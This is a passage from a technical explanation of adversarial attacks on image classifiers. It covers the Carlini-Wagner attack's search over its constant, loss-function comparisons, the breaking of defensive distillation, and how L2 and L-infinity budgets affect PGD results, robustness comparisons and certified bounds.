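Distances in the MNIST plot went up when c was large, although in theory a large c doesn't change the solution. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the search being greedy. With a large c, the first steps follow the direction in which f falls fastest and are barely affected by the size term, so the image can cross the boundary far from the nearest point.

Even the two-pixel classifier shows this effect slightly. Adam scales each coordinate's step separately, so when the penalty dominates, it darkens both pixels at the same rate, although the second has more effect on the gap. The image crosses the boundary near (0.614, 0.614), at a distance of 0.404 instead of 0.4. It then has to move along the boundary to reach the closer point at (0.66, 0.58). Only the size term moves it that way, and that term is hundreds of times weaker than the penalty if c is 100.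 The extra distance here is only 1%, but crossing at the wrong point can add much more in a network with thousands of inputs and a curved boundary.

The practical advice is to use the smallest c for which the attack succeeds. On the MNIST network, the resulting distance was within 5% of the distance from the best c in 70% of attacks, and within 30% in 98%. The smallest c that works is not always the best one, so the attack keeps every successful example it finds.

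### The search for c

Carlini (2016), in *l2_attack.py*, implements the whole procedure. With its default settings it works like this:

1. Set c to 0.001.
2. Go back to the original image, written in terms of w, and clear Adam's memory.
3. Take 10,000 Adam steps on the objective, with a learning rate of 0.01. Check the label at every step, and store the image if it fools the model and is closer to the original than any stored so far.
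4. Adjust c. After a failed run, multiply it by 10, or, if some earlier c has succeeded, go halfway up to the lowest successful value. After a successful run, go halfway down to the highest value that failed.
5. Repeat from line 2 until there have been nine runs, then return the stored image.

A run counts as successful if any of its images fooled the model, even if the last one didn't. The stored image can come from any step of any run, so the final c may not be the one that produced it.

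If Adam found the exact minimum every time, the nine runs on the two-pixel classifier would go as follows.

| Run | c | Length of perturbation | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 | 0.0025 | 1.99 | fails |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.025 | 1.88 | fails |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.75 | fails |
| 4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |
| 5 | 0.55 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |
| 6 | 0.325 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |
| 7 | 0.2125 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |
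| 8 | 0.156 | 0.391 | 0.05 | fails |
| 9 | 0.184 | 0.4 | 0 | succeeds |

The last five runs don't improve the result here, because the problem is linear and Adam was assumed perfect. On a network, they protect against the effect of a large c, which makes Adam's steps favor misclassification over keeping the change small.

A single value of c would not work well for all images. Rony, Hafemann and colleagues (2018), in *Decoupling Direction and Norm for Efficient Gradient-Based L2 Adversarial Attacks and Defenses*, recorded the best c for each image in an MNIST test and found values from 2⁻¹¹ (about 0.0005) to 2⁵ (32). Adversarially trained networks often needed higher values. *Augmented Lagrangian Adversarial Attacks* (2020) also reports that the best c varies by orders of magnitude across images and models, and attributes the search's heavy computation to this variation.

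Each run in the script starts from the same image, so the search for c doesn't protect against bad local minima. The paper describes a remedy similar to PGD's restarts, which is to pick random starting points from a ball around the original image. The ball's radius is the distance from the original to the closest adversarial example found so far.

The last step is rounding pixel values to the 256 levels of an image file, which can easily push an adversarial example that sits right on the boundary back across it. Carlini and Wagner repair such cases by changing one pixel value at a time until the image is adversarial again. They report that this repair never failed. Their success rates refer to the rounded images.

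### Seven losses compared

The logit gap was one of seven candidates for f. Carlini and Wagner paired each with all three box methods and attacked 1,000 random instances, searching over 20 values of c each time. The losses ranked in the same order on MNIST and CIFAR-10, so they published only the MNIST figures. The table below shows the average distance over successful attacks on MNIST using the change of variables, with the success rate in brackets.

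| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| Probability gap, cut off at 0 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| Softplus of probability gap | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| Shortfall of target probability below 0.5 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| Minus log of twice the target probability | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
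| Logit gap, cut off at 0 | 1.94 (100%) | 3.47 (100%) | 6.03 (100%) |
| Softplus of logit gap | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

The three losses that often failed have low distances in the last column because they succeeded only on the easy cases, and the average leaves out the rest. The distances also appear to be squared, despite the label "L2". The square roots of the logit gap's three figures are 1.39, 1.86 and 2.46, close to the 1.36, 1.76 and 2.60 that the paper gives elsewhere for the finished attack on MNIST. If they are squared, cross-entropy's disadvantage on random targets is about 12% in distance, not 25%.

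The method of enforcing the box constraint made less difference than the choice of loss. With the logit-gap loss and random targets, clipping after each step gave 3.41, the tanh change of variables gave 3.47, and clipping inside the loss gave 4.11. So the change of variables was no better than clipping after each step in this test, and slightly worse on the harder targets.

To explain the failures, Carlini and Wagner examined the target class's logit along the straight line from an image to its adversarial example. On the first 1,000 test images of each dataset, the logit rose almost linearly. The target's probability must therefore follow an S-curve, nearly flat at the original image and steep close to the boundary. A loss built on probabilities has almost no slope at the start, so c must be enormous for gradient descent to change the image. A few steps later the slope has grown exponentially,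 and the same c makes the descent far too greedy.

The two-pixel classifier can reproduce this if its logits are made 10 times larger. The gap is then 20 − 50r, and the wrong class starts with a probability of about 2 × 10⁻⁹. Suppose the loss is how far this probability falls below 0.5. For any c above about 0.32, the smallest adversarial example is still the objective's global minimum. But gradient descent gets stuck almost at once, because near the original image the size term's slope, though tiny, is larger than the penalty's. To get past the worst point, at r = 0.02, c has to be about 143,000, which is about two million times the 0.064 needed at the boundary. With the logit gap as the loss, the slope is 50 everywhere, and any c above 0.016 works along the whole path.

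The measurements on real networks look similar. When Carlini and Wagner let c range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, the shortfall loss needed a c of about a million on average. They also report average gradients of 2⁻²⁰ near the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example, a ratio of about half a million.

They attribute those gradients to cross-entropy, but this isn't quite right. When a target class has a probability near zero, its cross-entropy is about as steep as the logit gap. It is the true class's cross-entropy, which an untargeted attack tries to raise, that starts out flat. Rony and colleagues describe how this loss starts very low and grows by several orders of magnitude during the search, so no single learning rate suits the whole run.

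The printed formula for cross-entropy has the wrong sign, which would drive the image away from the target, and the fifth formula takes the logarithm of a number that is never positive. The table above shows the obvious correction to the fifth, but that version differs from cross-entropy only by a constant, so the two should have given the same distances. Carlini and Wagner's main finding still holds, because the failures of the probability losses are large and their cause is clear. It is less certain why cross-entropy did worse than the logit gap.

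Carlini (2016) asks users of the original code, *nn robust attacks*, to supply a model that returns its output without the softmax. If the model returns probabilities instead, the script still runs, but it minimises the probability gap, the loss that succeeded on 18% of the hardest targets in the comparison.

### Defensive distillation

The attack became well known for breaking defensive distillation, a defence by Papernot and colleagues. Distillation trains one network to imitate another. The defensive kind uses two networks of the same size and a softmax with a temperature T, which divides every logit by T before turning them into probabilities. A high temperature evens the probabilities out. The procedure has four steps:

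1. Train the first network with the temperature at T, for example 100.
2. Run it on the training images, still at T, and record the probabilities it gives to every class.
3. Train the second network at T to reproduce these probabilities instead of the plain labels.
4. Use the second network with the temperature set back to 1.

In the original tests on MNIST, the success rate of the attack that Papernot's group used fell from 91% at T = 1 to 24% at T = 5 and 0.5% at T = 100. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) repeats the original explanation that distillation shrinks the gradients used in the attack by a factor of 10³⁰.

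The shrinkage comes from the change of temperature. During training, the network's logits are divided by 100, so it learns logits about 100 times larger to give confident probabilities. In use, the logits are no longer divided, so they stay large. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), Carlini and Wagner measured the average sum of the logits' absolute values as 5.8 on an ordinary network and 482 on a distilled one, a factor of 83. With logits this large, the gradient of the softmax output rounds to zero, as it did for PGD on the two-pixel classifier with its logits multiplied by 100.

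Larger logits don't remove the gradient of the logit gap, but they change the value of c that the attack requires. On the same rescaled classifier, the threshold for c drops from 0.16 to 0.0016, and the script finds a working value on its second run. Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image for both distilled networks.

| Average L2 distance | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
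|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| MNIST, distilled | 1.7 | 2.2 | 2.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| CIFAR-10, distilled | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.92 |

Carlini and Wagner conclude that distillation added almost no value. That seems fair for MNIST, where they trained networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and distance (a correlation of −0.05). It is a little harsh for CIFAR-10, where the distances roughly doubled, although the perturbations were still too small to see.

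Using logits was not enough on its own. Papernot's attack, the Jacobian-based saliency map attack, changes a few pixels at a time. Its logit version also failed on distilled networks, because it adds up the changes in all the logits. It rejects a pixel that raises the target's logit by 10 if the same pixel raises the least likely class's logit by 15, even though that class could not become the prediction. The Carlini-Wagner attack avoids this problem because its logit gap compares the target only with the highest-scoring other class.

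Breaking the distilled network didn't strictly require a new attack. In their shorter paper, Carlini and Wagner went back to using the softmax output, but divided the logits by T first. They also made two smaller changes to Papernot's attack. Its success rate on the distilled network rose from 0.45% to 96.4%, with 36 pixels changed on average. On an ordinary network, the modified attack succeeded 86% of the time and changed 45 pixels on average. Dividing the logits by T also makes the minimiser that Szegedy and colleagues used in 2013 work against distillation. It doesn't help the fast gradient sign method, and Carlini and Wagner say they can't explain why.

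Training at a high softmax temperature can still make a network look more robust than it is. In *Exploring the Impact of Temperature Scaling in Softmax*, Xuan, Yang and Li (2025) trained ordinary networks at high temperatures, without distillation, and attacked them at temperature 1. On CIFAR-10, increasing the training temperature from 1 to 100 raised accuracy under 20-step PGD from 0 to 94.29%, almost the accuracy on clean images. Under an attack they label "C&W", with the same L-infinity budget of 8/255, accuracy rose only from 19.19% to 37.32%. They regard the PGD result as a surprising gain in robustness, and argue that attacking at temperature 1 does not weaken the gradients. But training at 100 and then switching to 1 is what made the gradients vanish in defensive distillation. Gradient masking is the most likely reason for the 57-point gap between the two attacks, and dividing the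 logits by 100 would be an easy way to check. Even the 37% may overstate the network's robustness. On the network trained at temperature 1, the "C&W" attack left 19% accuracy where PGD left none, so it missed adversarial examples that PGD found.

Defensive distillation is still in use. *A Structured Tour of Optimization with Finite Differences* (2025) trains its MNIST classifier with it at T = 100 to improve robustness, then tests optimisers on that classifier.

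### What the search costs

In the comparison of loss functions, each attack ran 10,000 Adam steps for each of 20 values of c, or 200,000 gradient computations for one image and one target. Trying all nine wrong classes takes nine times as many. The MNIST runs by Mądry and colleagues, with 100 PGD steps and 20 restarts, needed 2,000 gradient computations per image.

Many of the search's steps are a precaution. Carlini and Wagner found that Adam got to within 5% of its final result in 1,000 steps 92% of the time, and no attack took more than a few minutes per image. They estimated that their attacks were 10 to 100 times slower than earlier L2 and L-infinity attacks, which hardly matters for attacking a single image but does for testing a defence on thousands. Rony and colleagues ran nine searches per image on 1,000 images from each dataset, with up to 10,000 steps per search, and stopped a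 search early if it no longer made progress. This took 54,007 gradient computations per image and 14 minutes in total on MNIST, and 21,309 per image and more than 35 hours in total on ImageNet.

Evaluators therefore cut corners, and the results suffer. *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016) suggests fixing c to save time. Rony's group tried that with 100 steps in all, after tuning c and the learning rate for each dataset, and also tried four searches of 25 steps. On MNIST the results were:

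| Setting | Untargeted: success | Untargeted: mean L2 | Hardest target: success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed c, 100 steps | 99.4% | 1.59 | 31.7% |
| 4 searches of 25 steps | 100% | 1.74 | 69.9% |
| 9 searches of 10,000 steps | 100% | 1.40 | 100% |

The untargeted attack nearly always succeeded even with the settings that needed less computation, but those settings found larger changes. On ImageNet, the success rate was 100% with all three settings, while the mean distance was 0.47 with the full search, 0.99 with a fixed c and 1.58 with four short searches. An evaluator who used one of the faster settings and checked only the success rate would have missed this difference, and would have made the network seem two or three times as robust as the full search showed it to be.

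Software defaults create the same risk. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.carlini_wagner* defaults to five searches of 1,000 steps, a fortieth of the effort in the original comparison. *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox v1.0.0* (2018) replaces Adam with gradient descent and a line search for the step size, and stops processing an image once c passes an upper bound. All of these versions are called Carlini-Wagner, so a distance found by the attack is hard to interpret without the number of searches, the number of steps and the starting value of c.

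## What changes when size is measured in L-infinity or in L2?

Ordinary PGD and the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack use different norms. The same perturbation has a different size in each norm, so the attacks' results can differ for that reason alone. They can also differ because only one of the attacks limits the size of the perturbation.

### Many small changes or a few large ones

An L-infinity budget limits the change to each pixel value separately, whereas an L2 budget limits the combined change across all values. Because L2 adds up the squared changes, changing one value by 0.5 uses as much of the budget as changing 100 values by 0.05 each.

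The best attack on a linear classifier therefore has a different shape in each norm. Chan derives both for a two-class model with weights w. With an L-infinity budget, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, even values that barely affect the result. With an L2 budget, the attacker moves each value in proportion to its weight, so most of the length goes to the values that matter most. The same algebra gives the smallest adversarial distances:

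L2: gap / ‖w‖₂  L-infinity: gap / ‖w‖₁

Here ‖w‖₁ is the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of w's entries. For the two-pixel classifier, w has an L2 norm of 5 and an L1 norm of 7, which gives the same distances as before, 0.4 in L2 and 0.286 in L-infinity.

L1 and L2 are both cases of the Lp norm, which is the p-th root of the sum of the sizes of the changes, each raised to the power p. In *Exploring Sparsity and Smoothness of Arbitrary Lp Norms in Adversarial Attacks*, Duhme, Eilers and Jiang (2026) tried values of p from 1 to 2. For each norm they chose the budget that cut a model's accuracy to a third of its normal level, which is a sensible way to make norms comparable. Values of p between 1.3 and 1.5 gave the best compromise between concentrating the perturbation in few pixels and making it vary smoothly across the image.

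### Converting between the norms

For any perturbation of n pixel values,

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ √n · ‖δ‖∞

The left inequality becomes an equality when only one value changes, and the right one when all values change by the same amount. *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) uses these inequalities to extend proofs about L2 perturbations to L-infinity perturbations, which makes the radius up to √n times larger.

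Small changes to every value in an image add up to a large L2 length. A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, or 3,072 values, so changing every value by the same amount gives an L2 length about 55 times that amount (the square root of 3,072). *Adversarial Frontiers* (Scionis, Melis and colleagues, 2026) lists the standard CIFAR-10 budgets as 8/255 in L-infinity and 0.5 in L2. Changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 length of about 1.74, more than three times the L2 budget. Even the random noise that starts an L-infinity PGD run has an L2 length of about 1.0, twice the L2 budget. Spread evenly, the L2 budget lets each value move by only 0.009, or 2.3/255, but it also lets a single value move by 0.5, about 16 times the L-infinity limit. So neither ball contains the other.

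The inequality also holds for the smallest adversarial distances in the two norms. On an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, Carlini and Wagner found average distances of 0.0092 in L-infinity and 0.17 in L2 when they used the easiest target for each image. The L2 distance is about 18 times the L-infinity distance, and the inequality allows a ratio of up to about 55. For a linear classifier with weights w, this ratio would be ‖w‖₁/‖w‖₂, which is about 18 if some 340 of the 3,072 input values carry equal weight and the rest carry none. This is only a rough picture of a deep network, but it shows that the ratio depends on how many input values the model is sensitive to, so no fixed factor converts distances in one norm to the other.

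### Checking an L2 result against an L-infinity limit

Counting the Carlini-Wagner L2 perturbations whose L-infinity size is within PGD's limit gives a success rate that is too low to compare with PGD's. On the two-pixel classifier, the smallest L2 change that fools the model is (−0.24, −0.32). Its L-infinity size is 0.32, which exceeds a limit of 0.3. Changing both pixels by −0.286 also fools the model and stays within the limit, but the L2 attack favors the first change because its L2 length is slightly smaller (0.4 against 0.404).

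With more pixels the difference can be much larger. In a linear classifier with a gap of 2, one pixel of weight 10 and 100 pixels of weight 1, the smallest L2 change that fools the model moves the heavy pixel by 0.1 and each of the others by 0.01. The smallest L-infinity change moves every pixel by about 0.018. If the L-infinity limit is 0.03, the L2 attack appears to fail because its largest pixel change is more than three times the limit, even though the L-infinity change fools the model well within it.

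A perturbation that does meet the limit is a genuine success. One that doesn't tells the evaluator nothing about whether a smaller L-infinity change exists. (The same problem arises in reverse when someone checks L-infinity results against an L2 budget.)

Clipping the finished perturbation to the limit doesn't solve this. On the two-pixel classifier it gives (−0.24, −0.30), which leaves a gap of 0.08. An attack that enforced the limit during its search would have darkened the first pixel a little more to compensate. Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat (2026), in *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?*, measured the effect with L1 attacks, which tend to concentrate their changes in a few pixels. They capped how far any single value could move. Enforcing the cap at every step preserved up to 88 percentage points more attack success than clipping at the end.

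The cap did little to reduce the attacks' success on ordinary models. In all 18 combinations of attack, model and dataset, the attack kept at least 95% of its original success rate under some cap of 32/255 or less. In one ImageNet case, a cap of 4/255 raised the success rate from 63.5% to 67.25%. A tighter limit can't help a perfect attack, so the uncapped search must have missed some adversarial examples. Shirian and colleagues found more varied results on adversarially trained models. These tests used L1, but the finding about clipping applies to L2 results too, since an L2 attack also changes some pixels more than others.

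### PGD with an L2 budget

L2 PGD changes two lines of the L-infinity loop:

- In place of the sign step, divide the gradient by its own L2 norm, multiply it by the step size α, and add it to the image.
- In place of clipping to within ε, check the length of the total perturbation. If it is longer than ε, multiply it by ε divided by its length.

The L2 step has length α regardless of how steep the loss is, unless the gradient is zero. The L2 projection shrinks every change by the same proportion, whereas L-infinity clipping reduces only the changes that exceed the limit.

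On the two-pixel classifier with α = 0.1, each step changes the pixels by (−0.06, −0.08) and lowers the gap by 0.5. After four steps the image reaches the boundary at (0.66, 0.58). With a budget of 0.3, rescaling holds the image at (0.72, 0.66), where the gap is still 0.5, so the attack fails.

When size is measured in L2, keeping the sign step and changing only the projection would be a mistake. Sign steps change every pixel by the same amount, and the L2 projection only rescales those changes, so they stay equal even when the weights are unequal. On the classifier with 101 pixels, the attack would need a perturbation of L2 length 0.183 to succeed, 29% more than the smallest successful distance of 0.141.

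The final clipping to the valid pixel range can waste part of an L2 budget. If a pixel is already white and the gradient step would make it brighter, clipping removes that change, but the change has already used up budget that other pixels could have used. L-infinity PGD doesn't have this problem because each pixel value has its own limit. Duhme and colleagues note that Auto-PGD clips in this way, and that a later L1 version takes the valid pixel range into account during the search.

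### The Carlini-Wagner attack in L-infinity

The L2 attack can't be turned into an L-infinity attack just by swapping the norm. Carlini and Wagner tried to minimise

c · f(x + δ) + ‖δ‖∞

and got very poor results. The L-infinity norm depends only on the largest change, so its gradient is zero for every other pixel. Each step pulls back one pixel while f goes on pushing all the rest outwards, and one of those becomes the new largest.

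The two-pixel classifier shows the oscillation. With c = 0.2 and a step size of 0.05, the first step of plain gradient descent darkens the pixels by 0.03 and 0.04. The second pixel has changed more, so the next step pulls it back, bringing the total changes to 0.06 and 0.03. Now the first pixel has changed more, and the next two steps bring the totals to 0.04 and 0.07, then 0.07 and 0.06. The attack still progresses, though slowly, because only two pixels alternate. Carlini and Wagner found it nearly impossible to make progress on a network with thousands of input pixels.

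Their solution replaces the norm with a penalty on every change larger than a threshold τ:

c · f(x + δ) + Σ max(|δᵢ| − τ, 0)

All the large changes now shrink together. (The printed formula leaves out the absolute value, without which darkening a pixel would cost nothing.) The search goes like this:

1. Set τ to 1, which no change can exceed.
2. Minimise the objective, starting with a very low c and doubling it until the attack succeeds. Give up if c passes a fixed maximum.
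3. If every change is smaller than τ, multiply τ by 0.9 and repeat line 2, starting from the solution just found.
4. Otherwise stop.

The smallest L-infinity distance on the two-pixel classifier is 0.286, so a perfect search would succeed with τ at 0.314 and fail at the next value, 0.282. Because each τ is 0.9 times the previous one, the last successful threshold is at most about 11% above the true distance.

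Each round asks whether there is an adversarial example with no change above τ, which is a fixed-budget question. PGD can answer the same series of questions. Carlini and Wagner did this with the iterated sign method, PGD's predecessor without the random start, by trying different budgets and keeping the smallest that worked. Both attacks succeeded on every image, with these average L-infinity distances:

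| Network and attack | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, Carlini-Wagner | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| MNIST, iterated sign | 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.26 |
| CIFAR-10, Carlini-Wagner | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| CIFAR-10, iterated sign | 0.0078 | 0.014 | 0.023 |

The Carlini-Wagner attack is usually a little better, but not on the easiest CIFAR-10 targets, despite the paper's claim that its attacks are never worse than earlier ones. The two attacks differ little here when both use the same norm and look for the smallest change.

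### Is it the norm or the limit?

An effect of the size limit is easily mistaken for an effect of the norm. In *Are L2 adversarial examples intrinsically different?*, Li, Wang and Wu (2020) tried to detect adversarial examples by their input sensitivity, the L2 length of the gradient of the loss for whichever label the model predicts. Examples from "L2 attacks" had far higher sensitivity than normal images, but examples from "L-infinity attacks" did not, so they added a second detector that works on the pixels.

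But the three L2 attacks Li and colleagues used (Carlini-Wagner, DeepFool and the attack by Rony and colleagues) all search for a small perturbation and stop near the class boundary, while the two L-infinity attacks, PGD and the fast gradient sign method, use up a fixed budget. Li and colleagues explain high sensitivity by closeness to the boundary. This suggests that the difference comes from how each attack limits the perturbation's size rather than from the norm, and the two-pixel classifier supports this. In both norms, its sensitivity is 0.6 at the original image, 2.5 at the nearest adversarial example, and 0.6 again when the attacker uses a fixed budget of twice the distance to that example. So the sensitivity detector should miss examples from L2 PGD with a generous budget and catch those from the Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack. The question in the paper's title would be better if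 it were about minimum-norm examples.

### Does robustness in one norm carry over to another?

A change's L-infinity norm never exceeds its L2 norm, so a CIFAR-10 model that resists every L-infinity change up to 8/255 also resists every L2 change up to 8/255, or about 0.031. This is only a sixteenth of the standard L2 budget, and whether a model resists larger L2 changes depends on the model.

Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, prove that robustness in one norm can rule out robustness in another. In their example, the label is +1 or −1, one strong feature usually equals the label, and many weak features are mostly noise but correlate slightly with it. Suppose there are 10,000 weak features, each averaging 0.02 in the label's direction, with noise of standard deviation 1. Their sum averages 200 in that direction and has the correct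 sign about 98% of the time.

An L-infinity attacker who can change every feature by 0.04 moves this sum from about +200 to −200, but can't flip the strong feature. An L1 attacker whose changes can total 2 can flip the strong feature, but can move the sum by only 2. Whether a classifier relies on the strong feature or the weak ones, one of the attackers can fool it. For any classifier, the error rate averaged over the two attackers is at least 50%, no better than always guessing the same class. The proof covers L-infinity paired with L1, not with L2, and real images may not resemble the example.

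Weak attacks can make a network look more robust than it is. Mądry and colleagues trained an MNIST network against L-infinity changes of up to 0.3, then tested it with L2 PGD. It kept quite good accuracy at an L2 budget of 4.5, where some of the altered digits could confuse a person. Tramèr and Boneh cast doubt on that result by showing that MNIST networks trained in L-infinity learn to mask their gradients from attacks in other norms. For example, a defence that rounds each pixel to black or white removes any L-infinity change of 0.3 to a fully black or white pixel. An L2 attacker with a budget of 4.5 can still push 81 pixels past the halfway point, but rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so PGD can't identify which pixels to push. Even a network that Tramèr and Boneh trained on gradient-based attacks in L1, L2 and L-infinity together only seemed to resist L1 and L2 attacks,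 as attacks that use no gradients cut its accuracy to 52%.

The broadest comparison so far is by Scionis and colleagues, who ranked 20 CIFAR-10 and 10 ImageNet defences in four norms, using several minimum-norm attacks and a score that covers a range of budgets. The model that came first on CIFAR-10 in L-infinity, labelled C6, came 13th in L0, 14th in L1 and 16th in L2. The model that came first in L2, C11, came 12th in L-infinity. Their robust accuracies at the standard budgets show how large these differences are:

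| Model | Training norm | L-infinity, 8/255 | L2, 0.5 | L1, 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C6 | L-infinity | 66.7% | 62.7% | 7.8% |
| C10 | L-infinity | 57.4% | 65.3% | 4.4% |
| C11 | L2 | 44.0% | 77.1% | 43.6% |
| C8 | L1 | 35.7% | 62.2% | 51.7% |
| C9 | All three | 36.0% | 58.9% | 40.3% |

C10 and C11 make the cleanest comparison because they come from the same work and use the same architecture. Training in L2 instead of L-infinity lowered the L-infinity score by 13 points but raised the L2 score by 12 and the L1 score by 39.

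C6's fall in L2 is smaller than its rank suggests. It still resists attacks on 62.7% of images, and the models from 6th to 16th place in L2 are only about six points apart on a 100-point score. Its weakness in L1 is much more serious. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports a similar pattern for ten models from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences. On average, their mean robustness across several norms was 12.3 points lower than their robustness in L-infinity alone, and their robustness in the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Models trained in L-infinity were consistently weakest against L1 attacks. The size of these drops depends on the budget chosen for each norm, so they show that a weakness exists more reliably than they show how large it is.

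Across the 20 CIFAR-10 models, the rank correlation between the L-infinity and L2 scores is 0.05, where 1 would mean identical order and 0 no relation. Three models came last in both norms, and without them the correlation is −0.55. On ImageNet, the correlation is 0.90, probably because all ten models were trained in L-infinity, while the CIFAR-10 group mixes training norms. But that can't be the whole explanation, because the correlation is only 0.30 among the 11 CIFAR-10 models trained in L-infinity, excluding the bottom three.

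Training against several norms at once helps, but Tramèr and Boneh found that it usually added 5 to 10 percentage points of error compared with training for each norm separately. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) builds training examples with a version of PGD that tries the steepest step in each norm and keeps the one that gives the highest loss. On CIFAR-10 this reached 47.0% accuracy against an attacker free to choose among L-infinity, L2 and L1, up from 40.6% for earlier methods.

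### Is it enough to stop the L2 attack?

Carlini and Wagner advise designers to make their defences robust in L2, because a defence that prevents their L2 attack will also prevent their L0 and L-infinity attacks. This is reasonable if "prevents" means that the L2 attack finds no adversarial example of any size. The L0 attack runs the L2 attack repeatedly. After each success it freezes the pixel whose change contributed least, and it stops when the L2 attack can no longer succeed with the remaining pixels. If the first run fails, the L0 attack fails too. The L-infinity attack doesn't call the L2 attack, but it follows the gradient of the same logit gap, so a defence that ruins this gradient will probably stop both.

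The advice fails for a defence that only makes the changes needed to fool a network larger. When Carlini and Wagner applied defensive distillation to their CIFAR-10 network, the average distance to the hardest target rose by 80% in L2 and doubled in L-infinity, but the number of changed pixels rose by only 21%, from 24 to 29. The same problem appears at fixed budgets, where C11 has the best L2 result of the 20 models but a middling one in L-infinity. A CIFAR-10 model that resisted all L2 changes of up to 0.5 would be guaranteed to resist L-infinity changes of only up to 2.3/255, less than a third of the usual budget. A designer who claims robustness in L-infinity therefore has to test it with an L-infinity attack.

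## Why can an unlimited attack always succeed while a bounded one cannot?

Among all images with valid pixel values, there is almost always one that the model puts in the class the attacker wants. An attack with no size limit can change the original into that image, however different the two look, but a bounded attack can succeed only if such an image lies within its norm limit of the original.

### Why a solution exists

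If the model gives any valid image z a label the attacker wants, the perturbation δ = z − x turns the original image x into z. This perturbation meets both conditions of the minimum-norm problem, because z lies in the pixel box and has a wanted label. The problem therefore has a solution, and the smallest adversarial distance d(x) is at most the distance from x to z.

That distance is at most √n in L2 and 1 in L-infinity for an image with n values, because no pixel value can change by more than 1. The L2 limit is 28 for MNIST (784 values), about 55 for CIFAR-10 and about 518 for ImageNet photos of 299 × 299 pixels. Actual distances are much smaller. Carlini and colleagues put the median L2 distance between an MNIST digit and the most similar image with a different label at under 9, and the Carlini-Wagner attack reached a random target label at an average distance of 1.76.

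The argument assumes nothing about the network's design or training. The image z can be an ordinary test photo, and one z with the target label is enough for every x. An untargeted attack has a solution for every image as long as the model uses at least two labels. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021) rely on the same fact in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, where they note that an attacker with no limit can use samples from all classes.

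An attack can also start from z. Along the straight line from x to z, the logit gap starts positive and ends at zero or below. If the logits vary continuously, the gap must reach zero somewhere on the line, and repeatedly halving the line finds that point. Brendel, Rauber and colleagues (2019) describe such an attack in *Accurate, reliable and fast robustness evaluation*. It starts at the closest image that the model already classifies differently, finds the class boundary in at most ten halvings, and then follows the boundary towards the original.

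For the two-pixel classifier, z can be the black image (0, 0), where the gap is −4.3. The line from the original image to the black one crosses the boundary near the point where the Carlini-Wagner attack crosses it when c is large. Following the boundary from there leads to the nearest adversarial example.

### Why a budget can rule out success

With a budget ε, the image z is a solution only if it lies within ε of x. Even a perfect attack fails wherever d(x) is greater than ε, but a failed attack doesn't prove that d(x) is greater than ε. Only a certificate can prove that. A certificate is a mathematical proof that the model gives the same label to every image within a stated distance of x, so it covers every attack within that distance, including those not yet invented.

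Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, obtained such proofs with a program called Reluplex. Given a network, an image and a distance, Reluplex either proves that no adversarial example lies within that distance or returns one. They ran it repeatedly, halving the range of possible distances each time, until they knew the smallest adversarial distance to within 0.001.

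"Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples" used the Reluplex verifier to find the smallest L-infinity change that moves an image into a target class, for an ordinary MNIST network and an adversarially trained one. Over the 35 pairs of image and target class on which Reluplex finished for both networks, this smallest distance averaged 0.039 on the ordinary network and 0.165 on the adversarially trained one. If an image's smallest distance to a target class is 0.165, targeted PGD with a budget of 0.16 will fail on it regardless of the loss, step size or number of restarts. The Carlini-Wagner L-infinity attack would also fail if it had to stay within 0.16.

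These proofs take a lot of computation. Reluplex finished only 38 of 90 L-infinity runs on the ordinary network, even though the networks had fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Some defences use networks designed to make proofs easier. Brendel and colleagues tested one such MNIST network, by Kolter and Wong, with a claimed provable accuracy of 94.2% at an L-infinity limit of 0.1. If the proof is right, no attack within that limit can reduce accuracy below 94.2%. At a larger limit of 0.15, PGD reduced accuracy to 76.5% and the boundary-following attack to 69.5%. Carlini and colleagues also stress that a proof covers only the images that have been checked and gives no guarantee for new ones.

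Some budgets are so large that a perfect attack must succeed on most images. Carlini and colleagues point out that an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn any image into the same solid grey image. The model can give that image only one label, so the attack succeeds on every image from any other class. With ten equally common classes, robust accuracy can therefore be at most 10%. At a budget of 1, the attacker can turn any image into any other, so robust accuracy must be zero for any model that uses more than one label.

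### The same algorithm with and without a limit

Setting ε to 1 therefore turns L-infinity PGD into an unlimited attack without changing a line of the algorithm. *Improving Accuracy-robustness Trade-off via Pixel Reweighted Adversarial Training* (2024) reports how well a defended network held up against 20-step PGD as the budget grew:

| Budget | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| 8/255 | 43.65% |
| 16/255 | 10.70% |
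| 32/255 | 0.49% |
| 64/255 | 0% |
| 255/255 | 0% |

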